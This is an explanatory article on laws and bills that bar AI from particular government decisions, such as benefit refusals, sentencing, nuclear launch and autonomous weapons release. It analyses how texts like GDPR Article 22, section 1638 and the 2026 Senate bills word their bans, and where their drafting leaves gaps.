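# Laws that bar AI from specific government decisions: how they are drafted and how compliance is checked

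## Bans on AI in government decisions

Government agencies use software to sort benefit claims, to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial and, in the armed forces, to find targets. Some legislatures have responded with function bans, which exclude automated systems from a named government decision, or from a single step within one, however good the system is. The decision or step covered by the ban is the excluded function. Examples from American texts include launching a nuclear weapon, refusing a welfare benefit and sentencing an offender. The European Union has had a broader rule on automated decisions since 2016.

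The words "whatever the quality" are important to this definition because a function ban excludes a program that outperforms every official as firmly as it excludes a bad one. Senator Slotkin's office, in its summary of the *AI Guardrails Act*, a 2026 bill on military AI, says some decisions must stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, applies the same idea outside legislation. It lets the system build a queue of cases for human review but adds that the system "may not reject anyone on its own".

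### Rules that resemble a function ban

A technology ban prohibits a tool rather than its use in a particular decision. If a city banned police use of facial recognition, officers could not use it even to find a missing child, but they could still let another program choose whom to stop. A function ban would prevent this by barring AI from the decision itself, whatever the tool. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains a hybrid that specifies both a tool and a use. It bars police from live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) traces the Act's prohibitions to respect for human dignity, freedom, equality and the rule of law, and supporters of function bans appeal to similar values.

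A duty of care lets an agency use AI for a decision on the condition that it tests, documents or supervises the system. The AI Act takes this approach to public benefits. As *AllotNet* notes, the Act classes software that evaluates eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk and requires effective human oversight of it, but does not forbid it. Maryland requires agencies to carry out impact assessments, according to WashU Law's *Government Use of AI*, a survey of state laws. An agency that meets such conditions may use the system, whereas a function ban would forbid it whatever the test results. However, an oversight rule strict enough to make a person take every decision has the effect of a ban.

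A right to appeal operates after the machine has decided. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose website refuses a loan automatically and whose customer can then phone to have a person reconsider. The customer has to know about the right and use it. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes this right to contest a decision from a right to opt out of automated treatment beforehand and from a right "to exclude machines entirely" from particular kinds of decisions, which is the only one of the three that amounts to a function ban.

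It is unclear whether Europe's best-known provision on automated decisions is a ban. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. If this is a prohibition, an agency breaks the law by letting a machine decide, even if nobody complains, but if it is an ordinary right, someone has to invoke it, which people can't do if they never learn that a machine handled their case. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* reports a general assumption that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* treats the question as unsettled.

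### Reasons for and against

Sponsors of military bills most readily cite accountability as their reason. An officer or official who makes a decision can be questioned, disciplined or removed. A July 2026 press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office quotes an Army veteran who says that a bill on autonomous weapons "restores accountability to war-making". In the same release, Sofia Guerra of the advocacy group Win Without War warns of "rubber-stamp approvals". A signature makes a person formally answerable but does little more if that person signs whatever the machine proposes.

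The argument from dignity is that a machine's judgment wrongs a person even when the outcome is correct. A talk abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events listing, lists dignity first among three possible grounds for a right to a human decision, and Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, describes such a right as emerging in human-rights law. The legal scholar Aziz Huq disputes the premise in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He points to mass systems such as welfare offices, where an applicant must describe personal failings to a hurried stranger who may simply dislike them. An impersonal program might spare people that. His reply is stronger for routine claims than for prison sentences, because being heard by the person who decides is a large part of what a defendant expects from a court.

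Error at scale is the most practical of the three reasons. A caseworker who misreads a rule harms the people whose cases she handles, but software with the same mistake applies it to every applicant and repeatedly harms the same kind of person. The AI Now Institute's *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies* goes further, arguing that agencies overwhelmingly use algorithms to cut people's access to things like healthcare and unemployment aid, that the best mitigation techniques do not prevent this, and that some of the decisions cannot be repaired afterwards. The argument for a ban depends on those last two claims, because a duty of care and a right to appeal would be enough if testing reliably caught the errors and appeals reliably reversed them.

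The main objection to bans is that they give up accuracy. Huq argues that critics compare machines with an ideal official instead of a real one, when human decision makers are also opaque and biased and the state often acts without giving reasons, as in a street stop. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses this argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) and adds that, outside unusual cases and basic choices of value, AI tools often make fewer errors in total than people do. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it perverse that legislators most insistently demand a human where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in those fields. Adam-Prassl (2026), who wants more protection for human agency, nevertheless concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right has failed on every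 ground offered for it, including accuracy and dignity, and proposes involving people before, during and after the automated decision. Software has improved a great deal since Huq wrote, which strengthens the accuracy objection but does little to change the accountability argument.

Bans also take up officials' time and cost money. *New York's LOADinG Act*, a Manhattan Institute critique of a state law on automated decisions, cites an Alan Turing Institute estimate that about 143 million complex but repetitive British government transactions a year are highly automatable. Saving one minute on each would free some 1,200 person-years of work. Scale also worries people, because a mistake in one case in a thousand would affect 143,000 of these transactions a year. Delay is itself harmful, and Coglianese notes that some claimants now wait years for an official's decision. A narrow ban would preserve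 much of the saving, however. A controlled study at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which the Manhattan Institute also cites, found the gains concentrated in searching, summarising and writing first drafts. An agency could still use software for those tasks while an official made the decision to refuse.

### Six questions for the drafter

Drafters of a function ban have six questions to settle. If the text leaves one open, an agency lawyer, a software vendor or a judge will settle it later.

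1. Which decision? The drafter must name the excluded function and choose its edges. A ban on launching a weapon may or may not extend to choosing the target.
2. Which software? The programs that fall within the law's definition of AI or automated decision-making are the covered systems. A wide definition takes in an ordinary spreadsheet, and a narrow one invites vendors to relabel their products.
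3. How much influence? A great deal of government software is decision support, meaning that it informs or recommends while a person formally decides. The influence threshold is the wording, such as "solely" or "wholly or partly", that fixes how much machine contribution the law forbids. California's SB 1248, for example, would stop agencies from making a system's output the "sole basis" of an adverse service decision, according to a California Legislature analysis. An adverse decision is one that refuses, reduces or ends something a person asked for or had.
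4. What must the person do? Some texts ask only that a human be involved. Others require meaningful human review, which means review by a person with the knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome.
5. Who is bound? The answer might be one department or every public body in a state, and it might or might not include courts and the contractors who run software for an agency.
6. How does anyone find a breach, and what follows? A draft from the Wyoming Legislature (2026) would make agencies keep a record of the person responsible for each review. Other possibilities include audits, lawsuits and fines, or a rule that makes the decision void.

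An invented clause shows how easily a drafter can miss all six:

> No agency shall use artificial intelligence to deny an application for housing assistance.

A New York Assembly bill, *A 7278*, would require human staff to make state agencies' decisions about people's rights, benefits or services. According to the New York State Bar Association, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the LOADinG Act, said agencies already use automated systems to process low-income housing applications, among other things.

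Suppose that a family applies for a rent voucher under the invented clause, and a program places them 9,000th on a waiting list for 400 vouchers. The family will not get a voucher, but nobody has denied the application, and the clause does not specify whether the ranking counts as a denial. It also does not define artificial intelligence, so the agency may say that its ranking program is only a formula. If a caseworker instead reads a low score and signs a refusal, the agency can argue that the caseworker denied the application and that the score was only advice. The clause does not require the caseworker to open the file before signing. The voucher office may be a city housing authority or a private company under contract, and either could dispute that it is an "agency". The refusal letter will look the same whether a person or a program made the decision, and the clause provides for no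 record, inspector or penalty.

The word "deny" also creates a difficulty because an agency could let the software approve every application it rates highly and send the rest to an officer. The software would then have denied nothing, but the officer would know that it had not approved any of the applications sent for review.

### The main laws and bills

Most of the texts are American, and most of those are bills. Congress has enacted one military provision, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which states a policy and prohibits nothing (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in the AGORA database of AI laws). Members of Congress have since introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, Senator Adam Schiff's *S. 4697* (2026) and the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel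 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee has put a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Several members of Congress had sought such a ban in 2023. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version the House has passed with the Senate version, which has cleared only the committee. On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put guardrails in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

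Virginia has a short provision in force, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (Code of Virginia, 2025). New York has twice enacted a human-review requirement and twice repealed it before it took effect, according to the Manhattan Institute. CalMatters' *SB 1248* (2026) lists the California bill as held in committee. In Britain, a 2025 Act relaxes the limits the country took over from Article 22, according to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities.

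| Law or bill | Place | Date | Decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | EU | 2016 | Any decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Enacted |
| Data (Use and Access) Act | UK | 2025 | Same as Article 22 | Enacted; relaxes the earlier limits |
| Markey–Lieu bill | US | 2023 | Nuclear launch | Proposed |
| Section 1638, defence act for fiscal 2025 | US | 2024 | Use of nuclear weapons | Enacted, as policy only |
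| AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) | US | March 2026 | Nuclear launch, lethal force, domestic surveillance | Proposed |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) | US | June 2026 | Nuclear targeting and other military uses | Proposed |
| S. 4697 | US | June 2026 | Use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Proposed |
| Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 | US | June 2026 | Nuclear launch; use of force | Proposed |
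| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (H.R. 9729) | US | July 2026 | Use of autonomous weapons | Proposed |
| LOADinG Act, human-review rule | New York | December 2024 | Public benefits, among others | Repealed February 2025; partly restored December 2025; repealed February 2026 |
| A 7278 | New York | 2025–26 session | Rights, benefits and services | Proposed |
| SB 1248 | California | 2026 | Adverse service decisions | Proposed; held in committee |
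| Draft 27LSO-0034 | Wyoming | 2026 | Consequential decisions by public bodies | Working draft for 2027 |
| Section 19.2-11.14 | Virginia | 2025 | Detention, sentencing, parole | Enacted |

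## Nuclear launch

Bans on AI in nuclear launch have had backers in both parties. According to Liang, Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and three Democrats sought one in 2023, and in June 2026 the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee added a similar ban to its draft defence bill. Drafting a ban has been harder than finding support for it, because a launch is a sequence of acts by different people and machines, and each text bars AI from a different part of that sequence.

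### The steps of a launch

1. Warning. Satellites and radars pick up missiles in flight, and software turns the signals into tracks.
2. Assessment. Officers in command centres judge whether the tracks show a real attack, how large it is and where it is heading.
3. Options and targets. Military planners prepare strike plans in advance, each with its own targets, and advisers offer the President a choice among them.
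4. Decision. The President picks an option or declines to strike. No other official has to agree.
5. Authentication. The President gives a code as proof of identity, a command centre sends out a coded order, and the crews check that the order is genuine.
6. Execution. Crews in missile silos, on submarines and aboard aircraft launch the weapons.

A first strike needs no warning or assessment. A response to an attack must happen within the flight time of the incoming missiles, which is about half an hour for one fired from Russia and less for one fired from a submarine near the coast. The President may have only a few minutes of that to decide. Nobody can check satellite data that quickly, so the quality of the decision depends heavily on the assessment.

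### A human "in the loop"

Before Congress took up the subject, the Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The findings of the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a bill that Representative Ken Buck backed, quote the promise in full.

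"Informing" covers warning, assessment and the preparation of options, and "executing" covers authentication and launch. The formula therefore applies to every step around the President's decision, but it does not bar AI from any of them. It requires a person in each critical action and lets the department decide which actions are critical. It also does not define "the loop", so an officer who reads a software alert and forwards it within seconds arguably counts as being in the loop. A later administration can replace a posture review without asking Congress.

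In July 2024 Senator Ed Markey tried to put the formula into law with an amendment to that year's defence bill. The amendment, printed in the *Congressional Record* (2024), would have made it national policy to keep a human in the loop both for informing the President's decisions and for executing them, but it contained no prohibition. Section 1638, which Congress enacted that December, is weaker still.

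### Section 1638

The central sentence of section 1638 states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out the President's decisions. A positive human action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so that a weapon cannot fire just because nobody stopped it. Like Markey's amendment, the sentence covers carrying out the President's decisions, but it does not mention "informing" them. Markey wanted a person involved in every critical action, while Congress asked only that AI not weaken the existing safeguards.

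Congress was positive about using AI in the earlier steps. The opening paragraph of section 1638 describes "opportunities" to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, which it links to a lower risk of collateral damage. It then calls for particular care to ensure that the new tools do not expose nuclear forces to compromise. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode interprets the section as permitting the use of AI in early warning and strategic communications.

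Section 1638 does not prohibit anything. When Congress forbids something, it normally writes "may not" or "shall not" and applies the words to a department, an official or a sum of money. Section 1638 uses "should not", applies it to "the use of artificial intelligence efforts", and carries the heading "Sense of Congress", the usual label for a formal opinion. It does not require any official to report, test or stop anything. If the Pentagon installed software that fired missiles without any human act, members of Congress could quote the section at a hearing, but nobody would have broken a ban.

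Summaries of the section tend to present this policy statement as a binding requirement. The AGORA database's summary uses the verb "requires", and Encode credits the measure with "ensuring" that final authorization stays under human control. A policy statement can still guide how lawyers read an ambiguous statute and how the department writes its own directives.

### How the bills word the ban

The bills, unlike section 1638, use mandatory language. They differ in the software they cover and in the step they close.

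The 2023 bill would have denied federal money for using an autonomous weapon system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. In American usage, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The bill defines meaningful human control as human control of target selection and engagement, and of "the time, location, and manner of use".

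The bill defines the human role more fully than any other nuclear text, but it applies that definition to a narrow class of machines. It would not cover warning networks or planning programs that draft target lists for officers, because neither is a weapon. Its funding ban would also not apply to a chatbot that urged the President to launch. A separate passage states that AI should not make launch decisions, but it is a nonbinding sense of Congress, like the opening of section 1638.

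The 2023 bill, now defunct, takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from Pentagon Directive 3000.09 as it stands on the day of enactment, which stops the department from shrinking the ban by rewriting the directive. Such a rewrite is a real possibility. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on AI provisions in defence bills, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days.

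Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, S. 4113, drops the reference to weapon systems and prohibits the Defense Department from using any AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". This ban has no exceptions. The defence secretary can waive only the bill's clause on autonomous weapons, for up to a year.

Slotkin's office explains the clause by saying that the decision to launch "should remain solely with the Commander in Chief", but the clause refers to "execution" and does not mention the decision. If an AI system recommended a strike, the President followed the recommendation and crews carried it out by hand, the software would have executed nothing. A lawyer could cite the sponsor's explanation to argue that "execution" includes the President's order, but a one-page summary from a senator's office carries little weight against the words of a statute.

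Senator Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, S. 4656, has the same execution wording and adds "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". Planners do most of this selection long before any crisis. The bill does not distinguish choosing a target from related calculations, such as which warhead would destroy it or how many people would die, so a cautious Pentagon lawyer might advise planners not to use AI for any of this work.

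The bill also contradicts itself. Section 6 forbids AI in nuclear target selection and launch, but section 3 includes both uses in its list of "high-consequence" applications that an official at Under Secretary level or above may approve for deployment. The prohibition would probably prevail, but the drafters should have deleted the nuclear entry from the list.

That approval procedure is more useful for the earlier steps. The bill's definition of high-consequence applications mentions uses "relating to nuclear command, control, and communications", so the defence secretary could place warning software in the category. The department would then have to test the software under realistic conditions, complete a legal review, document how it can fail and keep records for later investigation. It would also have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards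 in extraordinary circumstances. Gillibrand's bill bans AI from targeting and execution, and its duty of care can extend to warning.

The Senate committee's draft, as Liang quotes it, bars AI and autonomy from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee took most of its AI text from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their version of the ban covers launch but doesn't mention detonation. It also begins "Except as may be provided in another statute", so officials who want an exception could look for one in other laws. It binds the Secretary of Defense, although the decision to launch belongs to the President.

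The draft's nuclear clause bars AI from deciding to launch, but not from carrying out the decision. Once the President had chosen to strike, software could authenticate the order and fire the missiles without breaching the clause. Bloomberg Tax, in *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), reported that the draft "essentially bans" the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, which is broader than the wording. The draft's separate rule on lethal force, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", might cover some of what the nuclear clause leaves out.

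Whether a law bars an automatic retaliation system can depend on its wording. Under a standing presidential order, for example, a computer might launch a fixed list of missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions on American soil and Washington stopped answering. Both Slotkin's bill and Gillibrand's would forbid this if the computer counts as AI, because the computer carries out the launch. Under the committee's wording, the department could argue that the President made the decision when he signed the order. The 2023 bill might not cover the system, because people chose the targets beforehand and a weapon that engages only targets chosen by an operator does not normally count as autonomous. If software instead made the decision and crews carried it out, the committee's wording would cover the case, but a ban on "execution" by AI would not. A law meant to bar both arrangements has to name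 both the decision and the execution.

The table shows how each text treats each step. "Closed" means a prohibition that is binding or would be if enacted. "Policy" means a statement without legal force. "Open" means the text does not bar AI from the step.

| Step | 2022 "in the loop" formula | Section 1638 | 2023 bill | S. 4113 (Slotkin) | S. 4656 (Gillibrand) | Senate committee draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
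| Warning | Policy: human involved | Open, and encouraged | Open | Open | Open, with approval if designated | Open, unless "for the decision" has a wide meaning |
| Assessment | Policy: human involved | Open | Open | Open | Open, with approval if designated | Same as warning |
| Options and targets | Policy: human involved | Open, and encouraged | Closed to autonomous weapons only | Open | Target selection closed | Same as warning |
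| President's decision | Assumes the President decides | Assumes the President decides | Closed to autonomous weapons only | Open on its wording | Policy: no substitute for human judgment | Closed |
| Authentication | Policy: human involved | Policy: AI should not compromise it | Open | Closed if part of execution | Closed if part of execution | Open |
| Execution | Policy: human involved | Policy: positive human actions | Closed to autonomous weapons only | Closed | Closed | Open in the nuclear clause |

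### A false alarm with a person in charge

Suppose that AI software combines satellite and radar data and wrongly reports that forty missiles are on their way to the United States. The officers on duty have no time to find independent evidence, so they pass the report on. Advisers present the options that planners wrote by hand the year before. The President chooses one and gives the code, and crews launch.

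The 2023 bill would not apply because no autonomous weapon took part and people controlled the targets and the timing. Slotkin's bill would not apply because people executed the launch. Section 1638 calls for positive human actions in execution, and the crews took them. The "in the loop" wording also covers warning, through the word "informing", but it is probably satisfied because officers handled the report on its way to the President.

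Gillibrand's prohibition would not apply either. It exempts AI that warns of a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the department's personnel or installations. Her bill's approval procedure might apply if the secretary had designated the software. The bill would then require the accountable decision-maker to have the information needed to understand the system's significant outputs, "to the extent technically feasible", and a practical ability to override it. The President could make little use of the information or the override because there would be only a few minutes to act.

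The Coons–Reed bill says that the secretary may not use AI "for the decision", and the best argument for a breach rests on the word "for". If it means that the software makes the decision, nobody broke the rule. But "for" can also cover software that only helps, as when people use a calculator for a tax return and then sign the return themselves. In that sense, the department used AI for the launch decision as soon as the alert reached the President.

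The bill offers some support for each reading. Its rule on lethal force allows autonomous weapons if there is enough human judgment, but the nuclear clause has no such allowance. This supports the wide reading, because it suggests that the clause bars AI even when a person makes the final decision. In support of the narrow reading, the bill's first policy sentence directs the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable. The wide reading would also cover any satellite image that software had sharpened before an analyst saw it. The narrow reading would probably win. If the drafters meant the wide one, they should have written "make or inform the decision".

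### Whether to close the earlier steps

The case for extending the ban to earlier steps is partly that a ban on machine decisions protects little if the President has four minutes and one source of information. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny (automation bias), and an officer who doubts a correct alert risks a different kind of catastrophe. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A ban that covers only the last steps does nothing to keep a person in a position to make that kind of judgment.

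The 1983 failure also supports the case for allowing AI in warning systems, because the system that failed was not AI in today's sense. Warning has depended on automated processing for decades, and excluding AI would leave officers with older software that makes its own errors. Better software might recognise a false alarm sooner and give the President more time, which is the reasoning behind the "opportunities" in section 1638. The effect of a ban would also depend heavily on how it defined AI, since a broad definition could force the department to switch off tools it already relies on.

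Another reason to keep the ban narrow is diplomatic. In a passage quoted in the 2023 bill, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the United States affirm that only human beings can authorize nuclear use, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. It is easier to ask a rival for a promise about the final decision than for one about its warning network, which it keeps secret and may not fully trust. Whether anyone could check such a promise is unclear.

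The case for excluding AI is stronger for target selection than for warning. Planners choose most targets without time pressure, so they lose less by working without AI, and the list of targets largely determines who dies. The 2023 bill's findings call "human legal judgment" essential in nuclear command and control, and choosing targets involves much of that judgment. However, Congress said in section 1638 that AI could reduce the risk of collateral damage in planning, and a planner barred from using a better damage model could choose a worse target. A law could let software calculate the effects of a strike but require a person to nominate each target.

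For attack warning, a duty of care looks more workable than a ban. Gillibrand's procedure is a start, although it depends on designation by the secretary and focuses on the period before deployment. A stronger rule would address the alert itself, and could require officers to check any AI-generated attack report against a second kind of sensor and tell the President whether they had done so. This would take some of the available minutes but give the person in the loop a specific task.

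### The fiscal 2027 defence act

Congress has not settled which of these wordings, if any, will become law. The annual defence act is one of the few bills Congress treats as having to pass every year, as Basumallik and colleagues note, so the committee's clause has a better chance than the stand-alone bills. The two chambers must still negotiate the clause, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that final provisions on autonomous weapons may differ substantially from the drafts.

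The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10, 2026 and approved it 18 to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). Gillibrand and Slotkin voted against the bill. It reached the full Senate on June 15 as S. 4784. On July 14, a motion to cut off debate on taking up the bill failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The tracker's last entry, dated July 27, is another motion to begin consideration.

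The House completed its version, H.R. 8800, in July, but the full Senate had not passed one by mid-October, the date of Cooper and Burke's comparison. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page has the House documents but no compromise text. In early December, Congress was still considering what to put in the bill. There is therefore no final fiscal 2027 text, and the committee's nuclear clause remains a proposal.

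## Weapons release

The nuclear bills forbid AI to perform a specific act, launching a weapon. Laws and bills on conventional weapons mostly restrict how the armed forces may use a type of equipment, autonomous weapon systems. None of these conventional-weapons texts states the excluded function as "the decision to attack a person", so readers have to infer it from what autonomous weapons do that other weapons do not. What each text covers therefore depends on how it classifies equipment. This approach works much better for a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own than for software that tells officers what to bomb.

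### The Pentagon's definitions

Most of the bills take their vocabulary from Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy that dates from 2012. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons mainly by who chooses the target:

- An autonomous weapon system, the class that the 2023 nuclear bill borrowed, can select and engage targets alone once activated.
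- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but an operator can step in and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. It still counts as autonomous, because it does not wait for permission.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that the armed forces intend to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

If a crew picks out a column of tanks on a screen and fires a missile that steers itself there, the missile is semi-autonomous, even though nobody controls it after launch. If the crew sends the same missile to circle over a valley and attack any tank it recognises, it is autonomous. Adding an abort button would make it operator-supervised, which is still a type of autonomous weapon.

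The definition of "specific target group" strongly affects which weapons count as semi-autonomous. The directive defines the term as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a type of target, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft". Without the exclusion, an officer could "select" every tank of one model in a country, and a weapon that hunted them down would count as semi-autonomous. The definition still leaves some cases unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether drones that then search for the tanks one by one are still attacking the group the officer chose.

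Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected and time the shot. The operator must decide which targets to select, and the directive defines selection as the "identification" of a target or group "for engagement". The software may therefore identify a potential target, but a human must identify it for engagement, which might take only a single click on a screen.

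The definition also depends on how armed forces intend to use a weapon. According to Just Security, some weapons could operate with full autonomy, but armed forces field them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as operator-supervised, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator must make the final decision on each target. A new operating manual could move such a drone from one class to the other without changing its software, and outsiders may be unable to tell which manual a crew followed. After Libyan government forces used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters, some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputed this.

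The directive imposes a duty of care rather than a ban. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, vessels or vehicles against materiel targets (equipment rather than people) and devices that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

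The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no time limit on the waiver. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers, which gives members a chance to object but no power to block a waiver.

According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordering the rewrite of the directive also calls for a yearly review. Slotkin's bill relies on the version dated January 25, 2023, and the 2023 nuclear bill also specifies which version it uses. Gillibrand and Schiff wrote the main definitions into their own bills.

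### "And" or "or"

Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, keeps the directive's phrase "select and engage", so a weapon must do both alone to count as autonomous. Senator Schiff's S. 4697, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, so doing any one of these is enough. Read literally, that includes a missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen, because it engages the aircraft without further help, and an armed drone whose camera picks out vehicles for its operator, because it identifies them.

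Schiff's bill also defines semi-autonomous weapons, closely following the directive, and its definition includes weapons that identify potential targets. The armed drone therefore belongs to both classes. The overlap is harmless for much of the bill, because the design and testing duties apply to both classes, but it matters for senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from that review only if it lacks the "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system", and the "or" in the definition of autonomous weapons means that almost every guided weapon has that capability. Senior officials would have to review nearly every new homing missile that uses AI. The drafters may have wanted that, but it looks more like an accident.

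| Weapon or software | Directive 3000.09 | S. 4656 (Gillibrand) | S. 4697 (Schiff), read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Both classes |
| Drone that searches for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Probably autonomous, but the key term has no definition | Autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
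| Software that ranks targets for an officer to approve | Probably not a weapon system | Probably not a weapon system | Probably not a weapon system |

The word "capability" is still an improvement on the directive, which exempts a semi-autonomous weapon if the armed forces do not intend it to act autonomously in any mode. Under Schiff's wording, a drone that could find and attack targets on its own would need review even if the armed forces did not intend to use it that way.

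Schiff's bill also copies the rule that a model of tank is not a specific target group. Putting the rule in a statute would stop the Pentagon from dropping it. Gillibrand's bill is the stricter of the two, but it has a weakness because it uses the term "specific target groups" without defining it. Her ban covers autonomous weapons but not semi-autonomous ones, so the department could narrow it by reinterpreting that term. If "all tanks of this model in this district" were a specific target group, a drone that searched for them would no longer be an autonomous weapon, and the ban would not apply to it.

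The list of prohibited uses in S. 4697 does not include autonomous weapons. The bill comes closest to a function ban in a clause on lost communications, which says that an unmanned weapon that loses contact with its operator must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not previously selected. The clause matters because jamming gives militaries a strong reason to let drones choose their own targets. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous and that can operate where radio control fails. But the clause also includes "general classes or specific types of targets" among the things an operator may have selected beforehand. An operator who chose a model of tank before take-off could argue that the drone was free to attack any tank of that model, even though the bill's definition of a target group rules this out.

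### Exceptions and waivers

Of these texts, only Gillibrand's bill contains a flat ban. The Pentagon may not "develop, procure, field, or employ" an autonomous weapon system unless it falls under a listed exception, and the Secretary must certify that each excepted system meets conditions on testing, legal review and human control.

The main exception is for local defence. An operator-supervised system may select and engage materiel targets to stop a sudden or massed attack on an installation with people in it, or on a crewed platform such as a ship. "Local" means a defined area or a high-value asset, for a defined period. Under the bill, a materiel target "does not include an individual" but does include military aircraft and vehicles, so a ship's gun could fire on a crewed helicopter but not on a swimmer.

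Another exception covers the "interception of surface-to-air missiles", which are fired at aircraft from the ground. It does not mention ballistic or cruise missiles aimed at the ground. A system that shoots those down would have to qualify as local defence, and a system that protects a city is not obviously defending an "installation". The drafters probably intended a wider exception. They also left out the directive's exemption for defending unmanned vessels and vehicles, which Schiff's bill keeps.

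The oddest exception on the list is for semi-autonomous weapons, which the ban does not cover anyway. By listing them, the bill subjects them to the conditions for excepted systems, including certification by the Secretary. Read literally, the bill would bar the armed forces from using an ordinary homing missile already in service until the Secretary had certified it. Deleting one paragraph of the bill would fix this.

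For any other autonomous weapon, the Secretary would have to ask Congress. The request would have to explain why semi-autonomous weapons or existing systems with a human in the loop cannot do the job and describe safeguards against "flash wars" and unintended escalation. The armed forces could field the weapon only if Congress passed a joint resolution naming it and its mission, and the approval would expire after three years. The Pentagon could object that a vote would take too long in wartime. To speed up the vote, the bill would limit Senate debate to ten hours, while other texts let an official decide.

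Slotkin's bill forbids lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", but the Secretary of Defense may waive this for a particular system for up to a year. The Secretary may not delegate this power, but may renew the waiver, and the bill does not limit the number of renewals. The Secretary must certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver, and that the chance of a result contrary to the commander's intent is no higher than the "documented error rate" of trained operators doing equivalent work in equivalent conditions. The Secretary must also notify Congress within five days.

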